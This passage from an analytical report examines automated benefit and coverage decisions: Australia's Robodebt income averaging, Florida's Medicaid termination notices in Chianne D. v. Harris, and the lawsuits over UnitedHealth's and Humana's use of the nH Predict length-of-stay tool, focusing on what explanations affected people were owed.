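Unless her income is the same every week, the average is therefore higher than her real income in at least one week, and an honest report for that week looks too low. Averaging can also benefit the claimant. If the woman had claimed benefit for all 13 weeks, averaging would have put her total entitlement $450 too high, because it would have hidden the four weeks in which her pay cancelled most of the benefit. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that some people did benefit. He asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it told him it had never modelled this.

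Australian law bases the benefit on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging earnings might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

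### Letters that people missed or misread

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined the scheme after a change of government. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the department contacted people about earnings from up to five years earlier. The department used the postal address or online account it had on file, although many people had moved or stopped checking the account. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people responded, so the department could have expected the software to average most people's income.

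Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The letters asked people to "confirm" their income, and many did so because the annual figure was correct, not knowing that the software would then spread it evenly across the year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on this averaging. The department's debt notices did not explain the calculation and often included a 10% penalty that the software had added automatically.

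Glenn investigated several complaints in which the department changed the debt after a person looked at it again:

| Complainant | First demand | After reassessment | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | Nil | The software spread her pay over a full year, although she said she had left the job in November |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | Nil | He did casual shifts as a security guard and confirmed his annual total |
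| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | The letters went to an online account she had set up for another service |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had her payslips but could not work out how to enter fortnightly figures |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address, where she no longer lived |

These people had complained to an ombudsman, so their cases are not typical of all the debts, but they show what a usable explanation would have needed to contain. If the department had told Mr S that it had divided his yearly pay equally between fortnights, he would have known at once what was wrong. He would still have struggled to prove it, because his former employer had gone out of business. Ms H tried to get payslips from a company that had changed hands several times, and staff told her it was not the department's job to contact the employer.

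### The department's defences

Critics said the scheme had a 20% error rate. The department objected, and Glenn agreed. The figure counted people who received a first letter, explained the mismatch and ended up with no debt. In the older manual process, that proportion had ranged from about 17% to 25%. The objection was fair, because asking someone about a discrepancy is not the same as wrongly accusing them. But the figure also did not measure how many debts were wrong among people who never replied.

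The department also argued that it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people the chance to supply better information. This argument is less convincing because many people had not received the letter, did not understand it or no longer had their payslips. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

Glenn accepted in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That qualification matters because a correct calculation from an average can still produce a debt that does not exist. Ministers nevertheless cited his findings for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

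The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry, and that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. The commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct but cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

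### Individual appeals and the 2019 court case

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Several tribunal members held that average income, without other evidence, could not prove a debt. The department carried out their orders in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal the decisions to a higher level of the tribunal. The first-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. In August 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the opinion finalised.

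Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 finally forced the department to address whether its method of calculating debts was lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded that September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings.

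The second applicant, Deanna Amato, learned of her alleged debt of A$2,754 when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Letters about the debt had gone to her old address, according to Carney (2019), a University of Sydney law professor and longtime critic of the scheme. The government conceded shortly before the hearing. According to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court's order called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The government had announced on 19 November 2019, about a week before the order, that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data.

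### Refunds and compensation

Recipients started a class action on the day of that announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly kept their money. The government then promised to refund about A$746 million and cancel the unpaid debts.

The class action settled for a further A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy.

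The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the first settlement orders and approved a new agreement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation.

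Most people who had paid money towards an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and others who prove a loss can take A$1,000. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. It pays nothing to people who received a letter, supplied their own figures and then got a debt based on those figures. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*.

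### Whether damages restrained the agencies

Damages did not stop either system. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings seven years before its supreme court allowed people to claim damages. Australia stopped using income averaging because of *Masterton* and *Amato*, two cases about whether individual debts were lawful.

The prospect of losing money in a class action led Australia's government to repay people. It promised the refunds only after its own lawyer advised that it would lose. In Michigan, most of the pressure for refunds was political. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), Congressman Sander Levin demanded a review of all the fraud cases after the 93% figure came out, and the agency agreed to examine the rest.

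It is less clear that damages will deter other agencies. The New Daily puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion, while the government had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion. A cost that large might concern a finance ministry, but taxpayers bear it, and it arrives years after the decision. Michigan's agency also had a financial reason to find fraud. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and that part of the refund money came from this fund.

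A proper explanation would have cost far less and come much earlier. In Michigan it meant telling people plainly that the agency was accusing them of fraud because they had not returned a form. In Australia it meant showing people the one division used to average their income. Neither explanation required a method for interpreting a model. But the Constitution already required Michigan to give claimants fair notice, and that duty did not restrain the agency while nobody enforced it. In Australia the department improved its letters in early 2017, adding the compliance team's phone number and using registered post, but continued averaging for more than two and a half years. Those changes do not show whether a full explanation would have stopped the practice, because Glenn still had to recommend that the department tell people clearly about averaging. However, the tribunal's members fully understood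 the method, and their decisions did not stop it either.

An explanation could therefore have saved many individuals from false debts, but ending the scheme took a case that the government could not settle one person at a time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies describe automated decisions in plain language and offer people a clear route to review. To allow scrutiny of whole systems, it also recommended that agencies release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that a body have the power to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider those on the legal framework and the auditing body. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms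 protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

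## Florida's Medicaid termination letters

The people who sued Florida over its Medicaid letters had a narrower complaint than the victims of Robodebt. They objected that the state ended their health coverage with computer-generated letters that left out the facts behind the decision, but they did not ask a court to find the state's eligibility rules unlawful or its calculations wrong. On 4 November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled in their case, *Chianne D. v. Harris*. It is the most recent appellate ruling on what such a letter must contain.

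The dispute arose when a pandemic rule ended. Congress had raised the federal share of Medicaid costs by 6.2 percentage points for states that kept almost everyone enrolled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026). That condition lapsed on 31 March 2023, and states had to start checking eligibility again. According to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, Florida sent notices of ineligibility to more than 182,000 people in three months and still had hundreds of thousands of cases to review.

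### How one mainframe decides and writes

Florida's Department of Children and Families decides who qualifies for Medicaid and sends the notices. The state has used the same mainframe, called the FLORIDA system, for both tasks for 35 years, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). The system applies eligibility rules that people wrote and is not a learned model.

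For most families, federal law uses an income test borrowed from the tax system. The agency works out who belongs to a person's household, adds up their monthly income and compares the total with a limit:

limit = percentage for the person's group × poverty level for a household of that size

The percentage depends on factors such as age and pregnancy. Florida sets a much lower percentage for parents than for young children, so the same income can end a mother's coverage but not her daughter's.

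Household size alone can decide a case. Suppose a family of four earned $3,000 a month in 2023, when the poverty level was $2,500 a month for four people and about $2,072 for three. If the limit is 138% of the poverty level, the children qualify as long as the family earns no more than 1.38 × $2,500 = $3,450. If a worker mistakenly enters three people, the limit falls to 1.38 × $2,072 = $2,859, and the children lose coverage even though every payslip on file is correct.

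The reason given in the letter comes from a table of codes. According to the National Health Law Program's proposed findings (2024), each code has a standard sentence and citations to statutes and regulations, and the plaintiffs wanted the state to rewrite both.

### What Chianne D. could not learn from her letter

Chianne D. sued for herself and her daughter, C.D., together with three people from two other families. The state had ended coverage for all five because it found their household income too high. They represented everyone in Florida whose coverage the state had ended or would end for that reason, on or after 31 March 2023, with a letter that did not include the income it used or the standard it applied.

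Chianne D.'s letter therefore lacked both numbers the state had compared. She could not check the income figure against her payslips, and she could not tell whether the state had left someone out of her household or used an adult's limit for a child. In the family-of-four example, a line reading "household of 3, limit $2,859" would make the mistake obvious.

Other letters were misleading. The court recognised a subclass of people whose coverage was terminated because of income but whose letters gave no reason, or only reasons that did not identify income. A recipient could waste her appeal period on a problem that did not exist. State employees sometimes could not work out whose coverage was ending or why, according to Venkatasubban's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026).

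### The trial and the order

Judge Marcia Morales Howard heard the case without a jury over six days in July and August 2024. Chianne D. and two other mothers testified. The state's witnesses included the director of its call centre and the employee who links its computer staff with its policy staff. That employee had started at the department as a caseworker 38 years earlier.

The judge issued her 273-page decision on 6 January 2026. The *Case Explainer* by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), quotes her finding that the letters "border on the incomprehensible" and violated due process. The plaintiffs had also sued under the Medicaid Act for breach of two federal regulations on notices, but they dropped that claim in July 2025. The decision therefore rests only on the Constitution, so a federal agency could not undo it by relaxing its regulations.

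Morales Howard barred the state from ending anyone's coverage over income until it could send an adequate notice. She also gave the state two months to send new letters to roughly 500,000 people who had lost coverage for financial reasons and had not re-enrolled, according to WLRN (2026), a public radio station. The letters had to tell people about the ruling and include "an unambiguous statement" of the financial reasons and of whom the decision covered.

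WUSF's *Federal judge rules Florida violated due process of residents dropped from Medicaid* (2026) reports that the judge refused to put everyone in the class back on Medicaid automatically. This was sensible, because some members probably did earn too much, and a bad letter did not make them eligible. But for a family that had already gone two years without coverage, a clear explanation came late and was only a partial remedy.

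### Florida's defence

Florida argued that its letters met constitutional requirements because they told people that coverage was ending, identified a reason and described the right to a hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026). The State of Florida's *Trial Brief* relied on *Arrington v. Helms*, a 2006 Eleventh Circuit decision, for the principle that a notice need not be "ideal" if it is reasonable in the circumstances. On this view, a court may not redesign a letter just because it can think of a better one.

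The state also argued that each letter did not have to include individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and recipients could get more information from the call centre or a local office, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026). Courts do presume that people know the law, because otherwise anyone could escape a statute by not reading it. But even someone who knew every income limit in Florida's rules would not know what income the state had recorded for her unless the state told her.

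The call centre was a better answer in principle, because a short letter with a telephone number could serve people well if someone who had the file answered the phone. Florida also had about 41 local offices. But the call centre blocked 54% of calls, and some people waited more than an hour, according to Avery and colleagues. People also need some reason to suspect a mistake before they will spend an hour on hold.

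Florida's third argument was that the court should follow *Mullane*, which requires a notice to be reasonably designed to inform people, rather than *Mathews*, which weighs the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. The State of Florida's *Initial Brief* (2026) contended that the judge had relied on decisions from other parts of the country that used *Mathews*, and that this had made a difference. The choice of test can matter because a judge who uses *Mathews* may require an extra line of text that would prevent many errors at little cost, even if the letter is already adequate under *Mullane*.

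The plaintiffs replied in the Florida Health Justice Project's *Answer Brief* (2026) that the judge had applied *Mullane* as the Supreme Court clarified it in *Goldberg*. Florida thought she had misread *Goldberg* too. The Supreme Court accepted New York's letters in that case, which helps Florida, but those letters followed a conversation with a caseworker. Florida's did not, so they needed to contain more of the explanation.

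Florida also objected on procedural grounds to the argument that its letters did not make clear what action the state was taking. It called this a separate "structural claim", which the judge had never approved as a claim for the whole class. The plaintiffs answered that they had brought one claim about inadequate notice, and that a notice is inadequate if the reader can't tell what is happening.

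### The appeal

Florida asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to put the order on hold during its appeal. The court refused on 1 April in its *Order of the Court* (2026). The state had to keep its pause on terminations until it corrected the notices. It also had to send corrected notices by 1 May to people without coverage, or reinstate them, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026).

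At the hearing on 12 August, all three judges doubted that the letters met even the minimum due process requirements, and one called a plaintiff's letter clearly defective, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Judges criticize Florida over Medicaid notices that don't say why coverage ended*. In November the panel upheld both the decision and the injunction.

Before Florida ends class members' coverage, it must now give them the income figures it used, Venkatasubban reports. The state had said it need not provide those figures. According to the National Health Law Program, it must also make clear whose coverage will end and why. Despite the objection to the "structural claim", Florida still has to fix the part of the letter that identifies the person losing coverage.

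The National Health Law Program's summary of the ruling gives this result but not the test that the panel used, which matters for later cases. If the panel relied on *Mullane*, a reasonable notice of this kind must include the figures, and an agency will find it hard to argue that including them is too expensive. If it relied on *Mathews*, an agency whose computer does not already hold the figures could argue that its higher costs change the balance.

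The injunction protects only people already enrolled in Florida Medicaid who lose coverage because of income. It does not cover someone who loses coverage for failing to return a form, or someone who keeps her coverage but loses hours of home care, as the Idaho plaintiffs did. It also does not require the state to compare this year's figures with last year's, which the Idaho judge considered essential. That difference is reasonable, because Florida's test depends on current income and a published limit, while Idaho's budgets could also fall when the state changed its formula.

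### Whether better letters were feasible

At trial, Florida's lawyers called the changes an "extra-large project" that would divert enormous time and money from other work, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). Changing a 35-year-old mainframe is difficult, and the judge accepted that the state would have to alter its template, but she found that its computers already stored the details. The plaintiffs argued that the department already printed case-specific facts in other notices, that it could add the income limit, and that none of this would disrupt its plans to modernise the system.

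The department had also known about the criticism for years. In a 2018 report for MACPAC by University of Minnesota researchers, state officials acknowledged that notices confused people and hoped a new system could include more facts about each case "when resources become available". Morales Howard accepted that the report existed and that the department knew of it, but not that it proved what the officials had said. Her finding was enough to show that the complaint predated the terminations, which began in 2023.

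In November 2023, without a judgment against it, the Oregon Health Authority announced that it was restoring medical benefits to people it had found over its financial limits. It paused further closures until it could update its notices, because it was concerned that people did not understand them. Florida objected that Oregon's action was irrelevant, but the judge admitted it as evidence.

Florida had changed the notices by 8 July 2026, six months after the ruling, according to Venkatasubban's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026). On the same day, the State of Florida filed its *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2026) in defence of the old letters. The case took almost two and a half years to decide, including 17 months between the end of the trial and the judgment.

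The department's quick work under a court order disproves the broader claim that the state could not readily make the change, though the work may have been expensive and the department may have postponed other projects to do it, as it had warned. The injunction made waiting more expensive for the state. Before January 2026, a bad letter cost the state almost nothing, and the recipient bore the risk of error. Under the injunction, the state had to keep covering people it believed were ineligible until it fixed the letter. The federal government pays about 60% of Florida's Medicaid costs, but its own 40% share still gave the state a reason to hurry.

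An order that suspends terminations takes effect at once, unlike the damages in Michigan and Australia. But while it lasts, taxpayers support some people who do not qualify, which also troubled the justices in *Goldberg*. That objection is weaker when the agency can correct its letters quickly.

### Indiana and Tennessee

Indiana had a similar dispute after it handed much of its welfare administration to a group of companies led by IBM and replaced individual caseworkers with call centres and shared electronic files. The state told some applicants by letter that they had failed to cooperate in verifying information such as their income, but did not name the missing document. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that these letters violated due process, but that the state could still refuse benefits to people who did not cooperate. An applicant who had sent five of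 six documents needed to know which one was missing, just as Chianne D. needed to know which income figure the state had used.

In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a case about Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the court examined the computer system more closely. Deloitte and other contractors had built the state's eligibility system for more than $400 million. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had broken the law in how it ended people's coverage, and wrote that getting coverage should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The system had placed some people in the wrong household and had failed to consider every category under which a person might qualify.

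A clear letter can expose the first of Tennessee's errors, because a mother knows how many people live in her home. It is much less useful for catching the second. A letter can correctly report that a woman earns too much to qualify as a parent even though the system never checked whether she qualifies because of a disability, and she would have to know that the disability category exists to notice the omission. Florida's injunction over income figures would not by itself reveal such an omission, which is one reason to test the system's rules as well as improve its letters.

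### What the ruling implies for a learned model

Florida's mainframe made the court's task easier in one respect, because it stored the reason for each decision, which was that one number exceeded another. To explain a decision, the department only had to print that reason.

Suppose a state instead trained a model on past fraud cases and stopped benefits for anyone who scored above 65. It could send a letter giving the recipient's score, 71, and the cut-off. That would literally disclose the figures used to decide, but the recipient could not compare 71 with anything she knows about her life. The Florida ruling was meant to let people see why they are losing coverage, so such a letter would probably fail. The case did not settle what the letter should contain instead. If the model used 200 inputs, a list of them all would be almost useless to the recipient. A short list of the most important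 inputs would depend on a method for finding them, and no one in the Florida case had to prove that such a method was accurate.

The answer is easier when a model supplies only one fact for an ordinary rule. If software estimated a family's monthly income from employers' records and the state then applied its usual limit, the Florida notice would still work, because the mother could compare the estimate with her payslips and show any error without knowing how the software produced it.

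## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and what appeal reversals show

The software in the best-known lawsuit over AI and health insurance forecasts how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility. Florida's mainframe, by contrast, compared an income with a limit, so the reason for each decision was already in the computer. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleging that it used the software's forecast, in place of doctors' judgment, to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth denies this. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, has not reached trial, but its early rulings show that a US court may be able to hear only a small part of such a dispute.

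The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage under contract with the government.

### A forecast of days in a nursing facility

Someone who leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy, known as post-acute care. The company naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. It started working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020.

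naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) in a similar suit against Humana. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company lists what the tool estimates. The list includes the length of stay, the likely gains in function, the help the patient will need at home, the risk of a return to hospital and where similar patients went next. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has said that this is not generative AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

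Neither side has published the formula, but an invented example shows the problem with using any forecast of this kind to decide when to stop paying. Suppose ten earlier patients resembled the new one, and they stayed 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 27 days. The average is 17 days, which is a good forecast for the group. If an insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, it would cut four of the ten stays short, by 21 days in total. Past stays may also understate need if some patients left early because an insurer stopped paying. A model that learned from their records would forecast short stays for people who need longer ones.

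UnitedHealth says it divides the work between care coordinators, who use nH Predict's forecasts, and medical directors, who decide whether to deny coverage. The coordinators, about 1,500 nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stays. They use the forecasts to plan for discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home, and to help choose the date of the next review. At the review, a coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth states that the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

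Even on this account, the forecast has some influence because it helps set the date of the case review, and a patient can lose coverage only when someone reviews her case. The plaintiffs allege much more influence than this. In the Humana suit, they claim that employees could not depart from the tool's output and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who did. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, which is about four hours for a forecast of 17 days. If the target applied to the average over many patients, it would be looser, since one long stay could offset several short ones, but it would still discourage staff from extending anyone's care.

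### Reasons only after an appeal

When the plan decides to stop paying, the nursing facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, usually at least two days before coverage ends. The notice, whose content Medicare regulates, gives that date and explains how to appeal. The plan's reasons are in a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which the patient gets only if she appeals.

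The judges in Idaho and Florida required the first letter to give reasons, but a Medicare Advantage patient must decide whether to appeal, often while ill, before she learns the reasons she has to rebut.

The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can restore coverage. A patient who stays in the facility and loses the appeal may owe the full cost of the extra days. According to the plaintiffs suing Humana, employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports.

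A useful explanation would say something like "you can now walk to the bathroom alone, and you need therapy twice a week instead of every day". The patient's doctor could check both statements. The forecast itself would help her less in arguing that she still needed care, because a figure of 17 days doesn't describe her present condition. But the forecast would matter a great deal if it were the real reason for the cut-off, because the plan might then send her a plausible medical explanation that a doctor had written to fit a date already chosen. She could not tell this from the letter.

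### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility, up to an overall limit, while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide. Coverage depends on the patient's condition, so a patient who recovers slowly does not lose it just because similar patients went home sooner.

Since January 2024, Medicare regulations have explicitly required Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained to insurers how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to help predict a length of stay, but it may not end care on the basis of the prediction alone. Somebody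 must reassess the patient before the plan issues a notice ending care. CMS added that using an algorithm that bases coverage decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances would break the rules.

A plan can follow this guidance without knowing how its model works, but it needs to know, and be able to prove, what its reviewers relied on. That is hard for outsiders to check, because a file may contain the same signature and standard phrases whether the doctor examined the records carefully or accepted the model's forecast.

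The rule also came too late for most of the Lokken plaintiffs, whose denials date from 2022 to March 2024. CMS is mainly responsible for enforcing it, so the families had to find another legal basis for their lawsuit.

### Why only a broken promise survived

The plaintiffs made seven claims, including fraud and breaches of state insurance law. UnitedHealth raised two objections that would have ended the case. The first was that the plaintiffs had not exhausted Medicare's appeals before suing. The second was that the Medicare Act overrides, or preempts, state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency.

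In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals but dismissed five of the seven claims as preempted by federal law. Federal rules already specify which services Medicare covers and how plans must decide, and a state-law claim that UnitedHealth decided unfairly would have had a court regulate the same decisions.

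The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's plan, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise by reading the document and finding out who made the decisions, without ruling on what Medicare should have paid for. Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider but confirmed that the claims covered only breaches of that document's terms.

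So the plaintiffs could win even if every one of them had been ready to go home. But the insurer would not break this promise if a physician who had never seen the forecast wrongly refused a patient more care. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) commented that the ruling had made similar suits possible, provided they challenged only whether an insurer's use of AI matched its contract. An insurer could try to prevent such suits by rewording the contract.

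The plaintiffs rely on a second promise, which is closer to a duty to explain. They say the plan required UnitedHealth to give members written statements that accurately listed every basis for a denial. UnitedHealth answers that they have not identified such a provision. It acknowledges a sentence promising a written statement "that explains why we said no", but points out that CMS regulates both of the notices patients receive. Whether UnitedHealth broke either promise may depend on whether the forecast really decided when coverage ended. If it did, a letter that gave only medical reasons was inaccurate too.

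### What UnitedHealth must hand over

The next dispute was over discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other its relevant evidence. In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two phases. The parties would first investigate only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the decisions about the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment, and the parties would exchange evidence about other patients only if that request was denied.

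In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the two-stage plan. She reasoned that it would save time only if UnitedHealth won at the first stage, and that otherwise the plaintiffs would have to litigate the same issues twice. Much of the evidence was also relevant to both stages. For instance, a training manual that told staff to follow the forecast would matter to the eight named plaintiffs and to everyone else.

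On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from as early as January 2017 (*Order*, 2026). The range starts two and a half years before the company began using nH Predict so that the plaintiffs can see what changed.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions; the names of those involved | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines on which it is based |
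| Use | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims; all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict | Records about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | None of this request |
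| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings it expected | The company's general revenue, value and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or AI in post-acute decisions | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Witnesses | Contact details for staff who helped decide to issue notices to 300 patients | The same details for every patient in the proposed class |

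ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* is only partly right to present the order as a sign that courts might make insurers disclose the "inner workings" of such tools. The plaintiffs get internal documents describing how nH Predict works, but they cannot run it or inspect its calculations.

The refusal makes sense given what is left of the case. The Lokken plaintiffs have to prove how people used the software's predictions, such as whether a medical director treated a prediction of 17 days as a deadline. Source code could only show how the software calculated the 17 days from a patient's record. An email to staff or a bonus scheme might show how the prediction was used, and the coordinators may be the most useful witnesses. In Idaho, the participants challenged the reliability of the formula itself, so their experts needed the weights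 and the data behind them.

An expert could also compare the forecast date in each patient's report with the date on her notice, which would not require any source code. A close match alone would not prove much, because an accurate forecast would also match the dates on which careful doctors discharged people. Stronger evidence would come from cases where the clinical notes showed a patient recovering more slowly than expected and her coverage still ended on the forecast day.

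Elkins cited an investigation by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations as part of the reason for the early starting date. The subcommittee's majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024, after obtaining internal documents and data from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The judge noted that the rate had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

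The Senate figures were a good reason to order the documents, but they are weak evidence about nH Predict. They concern refusals of prior authorization, not decisions to end a stay, and UnitedHealth states that its medical directors have never relied on the tool for those refusals. The figures also include types of hospital where naviHealth does not use the tool, according to a sworn statement the judge accepted. Other changes that came with naviHealth, such as stricter staff review, could have raised the denial rate without any forecast. A higher denial rate also does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

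### The Humana suit and the two timetables

Humana also used nH Predict, and its members sued in Kentucky in December 2023. According to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana denies that the tool made adverse decisions. In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings followed Tunheim's reasoning on the contract claims but let more of the case proceed:

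| | Lokken (UnitedHealth) | Barrows (Humana) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract and of good faith | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Proceeds |
| Fraud | Preempted | Proceeds |
| State insurance and consumer-protection claims | Preempted | Preempted |

Unjust enrichment means keeping money that in fairness belongs to someone else. Tunheim thought the claim against UnitedHealth depended on which treatments the company should have paid for, which is a question for Medicare. In their own claim, the Humana plaintiffs said they had paid for individual assessment by medical professionals but received an assessment by software. Jennings held that deciding this claim required her only to interpret the contract.

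The fraud claim is based on what Humana did not tell people when they joined. It adds a possible duty to disclose the use of an algorithm before anyone files an insurance claim. That disclosure could help a person choose a plan, but it would not explain to a patient why her own coverage had ended.

Jennings also explained why the plaintiffs did not have to finish Medicare's five-stage process. Most of their claims concerned how Humana made its decisions rather than what it owed, so they did not arise from a benefits decision. For any that did, she excused the requirement because patients who went without care while they waited could suffer medical setbacks that no later payment would repair, and because the appeals looked futile. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleged that Humana had sent her seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. She said it sent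 five more after another hospital stay. The plaintiffs also alleged that Humana paid most of the few claims that reached a federal administrative law judge, the third stage, so that nobody completed the process and got to court.

At that point in a case, a judge must assume that the allegations are true. If the plaintiffs can prove them, they will show a serious weakness in contestation duties. The reviewer could reverse each denial, and did, but each reversal applied to only one notice, so nothing stopped the insurer from issuing another.

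Neither case has reached a decision on class certification, which would let a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set deadlines of 15 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion, January 2027 for Humana's response and April for the final reply.

The Minnesota case has been delayed repeatedly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth could not meet the March order's 21-day deadline and received another month because it had to collect nearly nine years of records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the motion for class certification to 31 December 2026 and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. By August 2026, neither side had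 questioned a witness under oath about the facts.

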